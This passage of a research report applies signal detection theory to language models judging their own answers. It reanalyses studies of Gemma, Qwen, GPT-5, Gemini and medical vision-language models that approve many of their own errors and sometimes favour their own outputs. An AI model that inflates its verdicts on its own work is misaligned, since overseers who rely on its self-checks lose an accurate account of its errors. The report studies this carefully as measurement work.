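Witt and colleagues make an exception for tasks in which some trials contain no stimulus. If people have to detect a tone, anything that makes the tone sound louder shouldn't affect the silent trials. It would shift only one curve and so change d′, and Witt and colleagues conclude that c would then reflect decisions alone. This is true of the threshold's distance from the curve that doesn't move, which here is −z(F), but not of c measured from the midpoint, because the midpoint moves half as far as the other curve.

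*Sensitivity and Bias in the Resolution of Stream-Bounce Stimuli* describes an experiment built around this exception. When two objects move toward each other on a screen, a sound played as they meet makes people more likely to report a bounce. An earlier study had found a change in c but not in d′ and called the effect decisional. Witt and colleagues disputed that interpretation. The new experiment asked people to detect a weak tone while watching the objects. Sensitivity stayed the same, but people were more willing to report a tone when the objects bounced.

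That result suggests a change in decisions but doesn't prove it. *Defending subjective inflation* (Knotts, Michel and Odegaard, 2020) cites an experiment in which altering the excitability of the primary visual cortex, an early stage of visual processing, shifted the criterion in a detection task without changing d′. A sensory change can therefore shift the criterion by raising the evidence on every trial, including those with no signal. The exception is of little use for self-evaluation anyway, because every trial contains an output, so there is no equivalent of silence.

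Some researchers use feedback as another test. They treat a bias that survives feedback as perceptual, because people still see the Müller-Lyer illusion after they learn that the lines are equal. Abid objected in 2019 that religious and superstitious biases can survive feedback too. Knotts and colleagues reply that such biases are unlikely to affect simple laboratory judgments of what people see. Their reply is less convincing for a language model that grades essays or proofs, since a trained habit of approving might also survive feedback.

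### Reversing the question

If a model answers Yes too often, one possible cause is a bias toward the word itself. Reversing the question so that No means approval can test this.

Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019) used the same idea with people in *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*. Participants saw a slightly tilted pattern and pressed a key to say whether it pointed up or down relative to an imagined reference point. "Down" meant a clockwise tilt when the reference was on the right and a counterclockwise tilt when it was on the left. People who saw the pattern as tilted clockwise would switch keys when the reference moved, while people who favoured the "down" key would keep pressing it.

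With one reference, researchers can estimate only the difference between the decisional bias and the sensory bias. Moving the reference reverses the sign of the decisional bias, which gives a second equation and lets them solve for both. Of 32 participants, 30 had a sensory bias and 15 had a decisional one. *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* (2025) uses a similar principle. A single two-choice task can't separate the two kinds of bias, but two conditions can if the researcher knows how the biases in one relate to those in the other.

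Suppose a language model has c = −0.9 when Yes means approval and c = −0.5 when No means approval, with the same d′ both times. If the preference for Yes is equally strong in both cases, it accounts for −0.2 of the −0.9. The other −0.7 is a tendency to approve regardless of which word means approval. Dong and colleagues have tested language models with reversed questions.

The −0.7 is still ambiguous. A model would approve its own work under either wording whether it had a policy of doing so or the work looked better to it. Linares and colleagues point out a related problem with yes/no detection. Participants in their own task could compare the pattern with true horizontal, but yes/no detection has no natural neutral point, so it is harder to tell a strong signal from a low threshold. Judging whether an answer is right also lacks a neutral point.

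### Payoffs and direct measures of evidence

Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2023), in *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, tried to measure what people saw separately from what they decided. Participants viewed a line, then either classified it as shorter or longer than a reference line or reproduced its length. While viewing the line, they didn't know which task would follow. The researchers biased one group with the Müller-Lyer illusion, another by making long or short lines more common, and a third by penalising one kind of mistake more heavily.

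| Source of bias | Effect on the criterion | Effect on the reproduced length |
|---|---|---|
| Müller-Lyer illusion | 0.67 | 1.29 |
| Unequal base rates | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Unequal penalties | 1.08 | −0.12 |

(The figures are Cohen's d, the size of an effect in standard deviations.) All three manipulations moved the criterion, but only the illusion clearly changed the lengths people reproduced.

The same group modelled reaction times in further experiments. Penalties and base rates affected fast responses most, while the illusion affected fast and slow responses about equally. But these differences were only relative, and the researchers concluded that reaction times from a single condition couldn't show whether the bias in that condition was perceptual.

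A prompt can give a language model payoffs too, for instance by deducting five points for approving a wrong answer and one for rejecting a right answer. If c rises and d′ stays the same, the model has probably raised its threshold. This doesn't explain why the model was lenient before, because a higher threshold can offset leniency whether it came from an illusion or a habit. Payoffs are more useful as a comparison, as in the line experiment, because they show how a change of threshold affects a more direct measure of evidence.

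For a program, such a measure might be the model's estimate of how many of 20 tests the program will pass. If the model gives higher estimates for its own programs than for equally good ones by others, a lower threshold for approval can't fully explain the difference. A habit of praising its own work could still inflate the estimates, so this test is weaker than asking people to reproduce a line.

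Confidence ratings seem like an easier alternative, but they can be contaminated too. Knotts and colleagues argue that researchers should trust them as a guide to experience unless there is evidence of contamination. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues later found such evidence in two experiments with 204 people, reported in *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* (2025). Base rates and penalties affected confidence as well as decisions, even though the penalties carried no information about which answer was right.

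A model's log-odds of saying Yes have the same problem. The model says Yes when they exceed zero, so they combine the evidence with any general tendency to say Yes. If they are 0.5 higher for all of the model's own outputs, the difference could come from the evidence or from that tendency.

### When leniency is rational

A judge that wants to be right as often as possible should approve an output when the evidence makes it more likely to be good than bad. How much evidence this takes depends on the base rate p. By Bayes' rule, the judge should approve when the evidence is at least β times as probable for a good output as for a bad one, where

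β = (1 − p)/p

For two normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, the natural logarithm of that probability ratio is d′ times the distance from the midpoint. The best threshold is where this equals ln β, so the best criterion is

c* = ln β / d′

*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the formula in this form. Landy measures the threshold from the mean of the lower curve, which adds d′/2.

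Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right and its d′ is 1.5. Then ln β = ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, and the optimal criterion is c* = −1.39/1.5 = −0.92. With this criterion, the model approves 95% of its right answers and 57% of its wrong ones, and 85% of its verdicts are correct. With c = 0, it would approve 77% of its right answers and 23% of its wrong ones, and only 77% of its verdicts would be correct. Approving every answer would do better, with 80% correct. A model can therefore approve more than half of its wrong answers even when its criterion is optimal.

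A weaker judge should be even more lenient. If d′ were 0.5 in this example, c* would be −2.77, and the model should approve more than 99% of both right and wrong answers. A negative c is therefore a sign of excessive leniency only if it is well below c*. Interpreting Gemma's c of −1.34 in the trivia experiment, for example, requires taking into account that about three quarters of its answers were right.

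Payoffs enter as a second factor in β:

β = [(1 − p)/p] × [V(correct rejection) − V(false alarm)] / [V(hit) − V(miss)]

V is the value of each outcome. The numerator is how much better it is to reject a bad output than to approve it, and the denominator is how much better it is to approve a good output than to reject it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so base rates and payoffs have additive effects on c*. If approving a wrong answer is four times as bad as rejecting a right one, ln 4 = 1.39 cancels the effect of the 80% base rate, and c* is 0. If it is ten times as bad, c* is +0.61 and the model should be strict.

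Landy gives the example of airport baggage screeners. Bombs are rare, which is a reason to require strong evidence before raising an alarm, but missing one could be disastrous, which is a reason to act on weak evidence. People often adjust their criteria too little when expectations or rewards change. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* (2026) reports that participants shifted their criteria in the right direction but stopped short of the optimum.

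The choice of test set also matters. If an experimenter gives the model equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the optimal criterion, c*, is 0 for that test. A model that still assumes 80% of the answers are right will look too lenient, although the same behaviour would be ideal on its ordinary output.

Base rates can justify using a different criterion for each author. Suppose a model that is right 80% of the time grades its own answers and those of a weaker model that is right 50% of the time, with a d′ of 1.5 for both. To maximize accuracy, it should use c = −0.92 for its own answers and c = 0 for the other model's. It would then approve a larger share of its own answers, both correct and incorrect, because they are more often right. Here too, threshold and evidence are hard to tell apart, because knowing who wrote an answer can count as a reason to lower the threshold or as extra evidence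 that the answer is right.

### Why a model's own errors are hard for it to catch

A judge can also look lenient toward its own outputs when its threshold is neutral and authorship has no effect on its grading. When a model answers a question, it tends to choose the answer that seems most plausible to it. Wixted gives a similar account of forced choices by people, in which a person picks the item with the stronger signal and errors come from misleading signals rather than random guesses. If the model chooses a wrong answer this way, that answer seemed more plausible to it than the right one. The errors it later grades are therefore the wrong answers it is most likely to mark as correct.

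Suppose the model chooses between one right candidate and one wrong one for each question. The evidence has a mean of 1.5 for right candidates and 0 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The model gives the candidate with more evidence as its answer, so it is right 86% of the time. It then grades answers using the same evidence and a threshold of 0.75, halfway between the two means.

| Answers graded | H | F | d′ | c |
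|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 0.77 | 0.23 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Only the answers the model gave | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.57 | −0.75 |

The model approves 23% of all wrong candidates but 68% of its own errors, with the same threshold for both. Selection raises the average evidence for wrong answers from 0 to 1.11, but for right answers only from 1.50 to 1.69. With more wrong candidates per question, the selected errors would be even more convincing.

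The example assumes that the model grades an answer using the same evidence it used to choose that answer. If the model checks the answer in a new way, such as by running the code, selection matters less. Cacioli's answer probabilities fit the example, since they separated correct answers well from random wrong ones but hardly at all from the models' own errors.

Selection makes it hard to compare a model's verdicts on its own errors with its verdicts on another model's. The other model's errors are wrong answers that seemed plausible to that model, and the judge may reject them easily. One would then expect a higher F for the judge's own errors even without favouritism. The gap should be smaller between similar models, which tend to make the same errors. A fairer comparison would use only wrong answers that both models gave independently, because the judge has already chosen each of those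 over the right answer.

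## Models checking their own answers against known answers

In the most direct test of self-evaluation, a model answers questions with known answers and then says whether each of its answers is right. The answer key shows which verdicts were hits and which were false alarms. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) started this line of work at Anthropic with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They had models of up to 52 billion parameters judge their own answers to trivia, arithmetic and coding problems, and recorded the probability each model gave to "True".

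With no examples in the prompt, that probability usually stayed near 50%. Adding graded examples brought it closer to the actual share of right answers but improved the AUC much less. The examples mainly changed how high the models set the probability and did little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. For models of every size, a smaller model's answers were also easier to grade than a larger model's. A small model's own answers were therefore easier for it to grade than a large model's, so authorship can't be the only thing that makes an answer hard to grade.

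### How lenient Gemma is

In the trivia experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B gave very short answers without written reasoning. The model then received a second prompt with each question and the words "Your answer", and had to reply Y or N. Its verdicts had a d′ of 1.67 and a very lenient criterion of −1.34.

Some leniency makes sense, because Gemma had answered 75.5% of the questions correctly. The criterion that would maximise the accuracy of its verdicts is

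c* = ln(0.245/0.755) / 1.67 = −0.67

Gemma's criterion is twice as far from zero. The table compares the two using rates calculated from d′ and c, which give an F of 69% rather than the reported 68%.

| Criterion | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's (−1.34) | 98% | 69% | 82% |
| Most accurate (−0.67) | 93% | 44% | 84% |
| Approve everything | 100% | 100% | 76% |

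The extra leniency lowers Gemma's accuracy by only about two points, but it greatly changes which grading mistakes Gemma makes. With the better criterion, Gemma would catch 56% of its errors instead of 31%, and would reject 7% of its right answers instead of 2%. Its actual criterion would be the best one if rejecting a right answer were three times as bad as approving a wrong one, but the prompt contained nothing to that effect.

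These figures assume that the evidence distributions are equally wide, which makes a d′ of 1.67 equivalent to an AUC of 0.88. Drawing straight lines from Gemma's single point to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the ROC graph gives an AUC of only 0.65. The confidence Gemma stated with each original answer had an AUC of 0.74, which falls between these two estimates, so it's unclear whether the later verdicts discriminated better than the earlier ratings. An ROC curve drawn from the log-odds of Y would show whether they did.

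Gemma's verdicts also affected its second answers. When the researchers asked it to answer again, Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected but only 27% of those it had approved. About a third of the changed answers were right, and overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

### Wrong answers that Gemma did not write

Kumaran and colleagues also tested Gemma on wrong answers from another source. For 1,929 of the questions, they had GPT-4o write three wrong answers, or foils: a hard one that was plausible, an easy one that was on topic but clearly wrong, and one from an unrelated domain. Gemma judged these and its own answer to each question. (The last two columns are calculated from d′ and c.)

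| Wrong answers judged | F | d′ | c | z(H) | z(F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own errors | 59% | 1.78 | −1.14 | 2.03 | 0.25 |
| Hard foils | 31% | 2.57 | −0.78 | 2.07 | −0.51 |
| Easy foils | 11% | 3.07 | −0.33 | 1.87 | −1.21 |
| Unrelated foils | 2% | 5.08 | −0.14 | 2.68 | −2.40 |

Gemma's hit rate was at least 97% in every condition. A figure caption in the paper attributes the change in c to a "self-affirmation bias" specific to answers Gemma wrote itself, while the text of the same appendix attributes it to how hard the answers are to evaluate.

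The second explanation fits the numbers better. Between Gemma's own errors and the easy foils, z(F) falls by about 1.46 while z(H) falls by only 0.16. Since c is minus half the sum of the two, the drop in false alarms accounts for 0.73 of the 0.81 change in c. If z(H) had stayed at 2.03, c would have been −0.76 for the hard foils and −0.41 for the easy ones, close to the reported −0.78 and −0.33. A judge with a fixed threshold would produce nearly the same results because the foils are less plausible than its own errors. Gemma should find its own errors unusually plausible, because it chose them over the right answers.

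The row for unrelated foils is less reliable. A false-alarm rate of 2% gives a z(F) of about −2.05, which doesn't match the −2.40 implied by the reported d′ and c. At such extreme rates, a few verdicts can change d′ considerably.

The labels in this experiment are another reason to doubt the self-affirmation account, because the prompt called every answer "the candidate's answer", including Gemma's own. To favour its own answers, Gemma would have had to recognise them from a few words. It did approve fewer of its errors here (59%) than in the main experiment (69%), where the prompt said "Your answer". The label may have contributed to that difference, but the questions also changed.

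The comparison is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't specify which right answers the hit rates for the foils are based on. GPT-4o wrote the foils to be wrong, although the scoring counted up to 8% of them as right. If the hits come from Gemma's own right answers, z(H) could change only a little, and the change in c mostly reflects the change in F.

Second, Gemma's own errors come from questions it got wrong, while the foils cover all 1,929 questions, including many that it got right. Knowing the right answer makes a wrong one easier to reject. Suppose Gemma got a quarter of the questions wrong, and on those it approved 59% of the hard foils, the same rate as for its own errors. Approving 22% of the hard foils on the other questions would then produce the reported 31% overall. Part of the gap in approval rates between own errors and foils could therefore come from the difference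 in questions. A fairer comparison would use only the foils for questions that Gemma got wrong.

Trivia questions are also poorly suited to testing whether a model favours its own right answers over someone else's. Two people who both know the capital of Peru will write the same word, so the model can distinguish its own right answer only by a label.

### A smaller model and a different task

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the main experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered 58.5% of 3,500 trivia questions correctly. It approved 95.0% of its right answers and 50.4% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.63 and a c of −0.83. Qwen was about as good as Gemma at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but it was less lenient.

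Most of the difference in leniency between Gemma and Qwen matches the difference in how often their answers were right. Qwen was right less often, so its best criterion is stricter, at −0.21. Qwen was too lenient by 0.62 and Gemma by 0.67. With only two models, this match may be a coincidence, but comparing the raw criteria would make Gemma look much more biased than Qwen. Excess leniency also lowers Qwen's accuracy more than Gemma's: 76% of Qwen's verdicts were correct, and its best criterion would give about 80%.

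Gemma behaved differently on MNLI, a task that asks whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On the "neutral" items, it approved 54.7% of its right answers and 33.9% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.53 and a c of +0.15. About 59% of its answers were right, so its best criterion was −0.72, which means it was far too strict. Its verdicts were correct 59% of the time, no more often than if it had approved every answer.

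The researchers analysed only the neutral items because Gemma approved nearly all of its answers on the others. The near-neutral criterion therefore describes only the items where Gemma approved a smaller share of its answers, and doesn't describe the task as a whole.

### Confidence and the difficulty of the task

A model can judge its own answer with a yes/no verdict or a confidence rating. Psychologists call the original decision a type 1 judgment and a judgment about whether that decision was right a type 2 judgment. For example, deciding whether a film review is positive is type 1, and rating one's confidence in that decision is type 2.

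A type 2 judgment depends on how well the judge can do the original task. For example, an ideal observer might judge a set of reviews, half of them positive, using a single evidence value for each. It answers "positive" when the value is above zero and reports high confidence only when the value is more than one standard deviation from zero in either direction.

| d′ on the task | Accuracy | High confidence when right | High confidence when wrong | AUC of confidence |
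|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 45% | 22% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 59% | 14% | 0.80 |

Both observers use all of their evidence, so neither could rate its confidence any better. The second has a higher AUC only because it is better at the task.

Meta-d′ is the type 1 d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings that the judge gave. Dividing it by the judge's real d′ gives the M-ratio. A judge with a d′ of 2 on the task whose ratings look like those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1 has an M-ratio of 0.5. An M-ratio of 1 means that the ratings use all of the evidence behind the original decisions.

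Some evidence suggests that language models resemble this observer on simple tasks. In the ideal case, confidence in right answers rises as a task gets easier, while confidence in wrong answers falls, because the evidence on an easy item rarely points strongly to the wrong answer. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, found this pattern in simple visual tasks, such as comparing the contrast of two patches. They measured confidence as the gap between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers. In complex visual reasoning, the gap still predicted which answers were right, but the full pattern disappeared.

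*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) measured meta-d′ for three models on three tasks, each with two possible answers. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 in the same reply as their answer. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others.

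| Task | Model | d′ | meta-d′ | M-ratio | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
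| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All the M-ratios are below 1, so every model's ratings left out some of the information behind its answers. GPT-5's ratings used a similar share of this information in all three tasks, although its AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.87. Across the nine results, AUC closely followed d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9. AUC and M-ratio can rank results differently. For example, DeepSeek on sentiment has a higher AUC than Mistral on speech and writing, but a lower M-ratio.

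Coarse ratings probably explain part of the difference. An ideal observer with a meta-d′ of 0.86 would have an AUC of about 0.64 if it could give any rating, but Mistral's AUC in the last task was only 0.55. Outside the sentiment task, the models used less of the five-point scale, and ties between ratings lower the AUC.

AUC is the relevant measure for deciding which answers to trust, because that only requires ratings that separate right answers from wrong ones, regardless of why they do. The M-ratio is more useful for deciding what to fix. A model with a low M-ratio could give better ratings without getting better at the task, while a model with an M-ratio near 1 has little left to gain that way. Servajean and Servajean acknowledge that recent work has questioned whether the M-ratio is fully independent of d′ and of bias.

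In a second experiment, the researchers warned the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk if it was wrong. GPT-5 became much more reluctant to give the risky answer. In the speech task, its type 1 criterion was −1.21 when one answer was risky and +1.00 when the other was. The other two models usually shifted away from the risky answer too, but by less. In a few cases d′ also changed, by as much as 41% for GPT-5 in the missing-word task. The type 1 criteria describe the original decisions, so they don't show whether a warning would make a model stricter when checking its finished answers.

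### Why meta-d′ does not suit open questions

Meta-d′ requires a type 1 decision between two alternatives. A question such as "Who painted this?" has thousands of possible answers, so there is no d′ for the original task and no standard M-ratio (meta-d′ divided by d′). *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) used the M-ratio for such questions by treating right and wrong answers as the two alternatives. But d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of correctness and confidence, so their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does. The remaining differences between models almost perfectly followed the slopes of their z-ROCs, which reflect how much the spreads of the two evidence distributions differ.

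Cacioli has since dropped the M-ratio from the paper. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) still cites the old finding that AUC and the M-ratio rank models in opposite orders.

His replacement is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. It is 0 if confidence carries no information about correctness, and it works for any kind of question. But in his data, it ranked the models in the same order as AUC.

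A d′ calculated from a model's verdicts on its own answers, such as Gemma's 1.67, is still meaningful for open questions. But a model with a higher d′ may be better at judging itself or may make errors that are easier to spot, and d′ can't show which.

### Confidence as willingness to commit

Stated confidence may also reflect whether a model will stand by its answer more than whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an average gap in AUC of 0.16. There was no reliable gap for the probabilities the models had assigned to their answers.

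The gap alone is weak evidence, because if a model withholds every answer whose confidence falls below some threshold, confidence will predict the choice to answer or withhold very well even if it is purely an estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the answer probabilities could predict. In the four models that did not reason in writing, the remainder still predicted the choice (median AUC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Stated confidence in these models seems to include a willingness to commit that has little to do with correctness.

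That conclusion depends on answer probabilities capturing most of the evidence. These probabilities are less informative about correctness in models that reason before answering, where stated confidence predicted correctness better than answer probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

If a model's willingness to commit varies from answer to answer for reasons unrelated to correctness, the variation adds noise to the ratings and lowers d′, so this kind of bias is easy to mistake for poor discrimination.

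Forecasts made before a model attempts a problem can also show a large bias. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a model for its chance of resolving each of 87 mathematical conjectures. Its forecasts averaged 62%, but it resolved only nine conjectures (10%). It tended to give higher chances to the conjectures it resolved, so the forecasts carried some information, though any estimate of how much is rough with only nine successes.

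### When the answer key is wrong

All of these measurements rely on knowing which answers are right. Cacioli's study shows that an automatic answer key can be badly misleading. The study covers 224,000 answers from four models to trivia and search-engine questions, and again uses average log-probability to measure confidence. Earlier versions reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence.

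In July 2026 Cacioli withdrew that finding. The scoring program had compared each answer with a list of accepted answers, and it often marked a correct answer wrong when the model put the right name inside a longer sentence. A check against 1,200 human judgments showed that the program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Cacioli changed the program to accept any answer that contained an accepted name, which raised its agreement with the human judges from 76% to 86%. The table gives the results for trivia.

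| Model | Accuracy, old key | Accuracy, new key | AUC, old key | AUC, new key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 43% | 56% | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 43% | 48% | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54% | 58% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60% | 63% | 0.75 | 0.76 |

With the old answer key, the ranking by AUC was the exact reverse of the ranking by accuracy. With the new key, Mistral fell from first to third on AUC, and on the search-engine questions the rankings by accuracy and informativeness were unrelated. Other findings held with both keys, including that confidence was least informative about science and technology for all four models.

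The correction also undermines the ranking of Mistral above Llama-Instruct in Cacioli's earlier temperature study, which used the same answers from three of these models. With the new key, Mistral's d_a is 1.12 and Llama-Instruct's is 1.35.

Random errors in an answer key make a judge look worse at discriminating, because they mix right answers in with the wrong ones. Mistral's AUC was too high, so the errors in grading its answers can't have been random. Mistral was the wordiest of the four models, and long answers tended to be marked wrong. If long answers also had lower average log-probabilities, confidence would have seemed to predict correctness when it was partly predicting length.

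For a model that gives yes/no verdicts, the main danger is an inflated false-alarm rate. Human judges who checked 630 more responses found that, even after the correction, 18.4% of the answers Cacioli's program rejected were right. Scored against such a key, a model that judged every answer correctly would still appear to approve 18% of wrong answers.

Kumaran and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare Gemma's answers with the key. It agreed with exact text matching on 93.2% of the original answers and disagreed on about 490. F is calculated from the wrong answers, and there were only about 1,760 of these, so the choice of scorer could change a good part of that set.

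Nobody has measured how many of the Gemma answers marked wrong were actually right. If 18.4% of them were, and Gemma approved those as often as its other right answers, its true F would be about 63% instead of 69%. Its d′ would rise from 1.67 to 1.85 and its c from −1.34 to −1.25. Gemma would still be lenient, but somewhat less so than in the published figures, and it would be better at spotting its errors.

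In this example, right answers would make up about a quarter of the apparent false alarms but only about 1% of the apparent correct rejections. A researcher who can check only some answers by hand should therefore start with those the key rejects and the model approves.

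## Comparing a model's own outputs with those of other models

A judge that approves most of its own errors may also approve most of other models' errors. To test whether authorship matters, researchers have the same judge grade outputs of known quality, some its own and some by other models. They then calculate the judge's hit and false-alarm rates separately for the two groups.

Suppose a judge approves 84% of other models' good outputs and 50% of their bad ones, but 69% of its own bad ones. Its hit rate on its own good outputs shows whether its discrimination, its response bias, or both differ when it grades its own work.

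| Outputs graded | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.99 | −0.50 |
| Its own, if only the criterion shifts | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.98 | −0.99 |
| Its own, if only its errors look better | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.50 | −0.75 |

Only the criterion shift raises H as well. F for the model's own outputs is the same in both rows, so a study that tests only errors can't distinguish the two cases.

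Models also differ in how convincing their errors are. If every judge misses one model's errors, that model will seem to favour itself when it grades its own work. The better designs therefore have several models grade one another's outputs as well as their own.

### Steps in olympiad proofs

For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write proofs for 80 recent olympiad problems. Mathematical experts graded 1,860 steps from 200 of the proofs and marked 58% correct. They counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier error. Then 29 models, including the three that wrote the proofs, graded the same steps. The table gives pooled results for those three and for OpenAI's o4-mini (d′ and c are this report's additions).

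| Judge | H | F | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% | 0.87 | 2.38 | −0.39 |
| o4-mini | 98% | 48% | 0.75 | 2.02 | −0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% | 0.83 | 1.97 | −0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 56% | 0.71 | 1.80 | −1.06 |

Pandit and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that weaker judges mark nearly every step correct because they can't find mistakes. By d′, o4-mini tells right steps from wrong ones about as well as Gemini does, but its balanced accuracy is lower because it is more lenient. The weakest judges are both lenient and poor at discrimination. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, has a d′ of 0.88 and a c of −1.71.

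Gemini approved 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's, a difference of 0.43 z units. It also had its highest false-alarm rate on its own solutions. Both differences fit a criterion shift, but a pure shift would also raise the false-alarm rate by 0.43 z units. For instance, if Gemini approved 21% of GPT-5's wrong steps, it would have to approve 35% of its own.

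The paper's text ranks the false-alarm rates by which model wrote the solutions, but doesn't state them. Gemini's F on its own solutions was the highest of the three, so it must be at least the pooled 21.4%. This means that on its own work, Gemini's c was −0.34 or lower and its d′ was at most 2.26. Gemini was more lenient toward its own steps than toward the whole set, but its discrimination could have been better or worse.

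The false alarms may have little to do with authorship, though. GPT-5 also had its highest false-alarm rate on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors seem to have been hard for any judge to catch. A similar difference between authors is harder to reconcile with the hits, because GPT-5 and Gemini each approved correct steps more often in their own solutions. If one author's correct steps were simply clearer, both judges should have approved that author's steps more often. However, GPT-5's hit rate varied little between authors, and verdicts on steps from the same solution tend to be correlated, so the evidence is weaker than 1,860 steps would suggest.

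### Answers about medical images

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on five sets of medical questions. Each model answered a question about an image and then judged its own answer in a fresh conversation. On average, the models approved 71.0% of their wrong answers.

The paper's results table gives F and balanced accuracy for each dataset, and the hit rate follows from them:

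H = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1 + F

Averaged over the datasets, H is about 84% and F is about 73%, slightly above the headline figure. These rates give a d′ of only 0.38 and a c of −0.80, though both values are rough because the rates are averaged over six models. The models' base rates don't justify this leniency, since only about 41% of their answers were right. The most accurate criterion for a judge with such a low d′ would be about +0.9, which would reject most answers.

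Jin and colleagues tested whether six models were especially lenient toward their own errors by having each model judge every wrong answer from all six, without being told which model wrote it. This produced 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 answers. They fitted a logistic regression that controlled for each judge's general leniency, how readily judges accepted each model's errors, and differences between questions. All six models were still more likely to approve a wrong answer if it was their own, with odds ratios from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 for MedGemma-1.5-4B. A judge that approves 60% of comparable errors by other models would approve 78% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.32, and 93% at 8.53.

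This is strong evidence that authorship is related to false alarms. But every answer in the analysis was wrong, so the hit rate can't be calculated, and the odds ratios are consistent with either row for own outputs in the first table. Selection could also produce this result, because a model's own error is the wrong answer it found most plausible.

A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix fills this gap. Jin and colleagues selected 1,200 answers, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones from each model and dataset, and again had all six models judge every answer. They then estimated how much more often each model approved its own answers than other models' answers.

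| Judge | Extra approval of own right answers (points) | Extra approval of own wrong answers (points) | Odds ratio, wrong versus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13.1 | 14.0 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 10.0 | 36.0 | 3.52 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 12.9 | 5.8 | 0.72 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 14.0 | 13.0 | 0.82 |
| Lingshu-7B | 4.8 | 18.7 | 1.66 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 8.1 | 18.1 | 0.99 |

The last column gives the odds ratio between the two preferences. A value above 1 means that a model favoured its own wrong answers more than its right ones.

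On average, the models gave an extra 10.5 points of approval to their own right answers and an extra 17.6 to their own wrong answers. The difference is 7.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). Jin and colleagues conclude that a general preference for its own outputs can't fully explain why a model approves its own errors.

That conclusion depends on measuring in percentage points, where the same shift looks smaller for right answers because their approval rates are closer to 100%. Starting from the average H of 84% and F of 73%, the two preferences correspond to shifts of about 0.37 and 0.48 z units, which would leave d′ only about 0.1 lower for a model's own answers. Similarly, four of the six odds ratios are below 1, but none differs reliably from 1 after correction for multiple tests. For most of these models, the result looks close to a pure criterion shift. Gemma is the most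 likely exception, because it favored its own answers far more when they were wrong than when they were right. Each model graded only 100 right and 100 wrong answers of its own, so the test could easily miss a moderate loss of discrimination.

A judge may have a lower criterion for its own answers without favouring them. It might answer the question itself and approve any answer that matches. It would then approve nearly all of its own earlier answers, right or wrong. It would approve fewer of the other models' answers, because it would sometimes disagree with a right answer, and because two models that are both wrong would often have made different mistakes.

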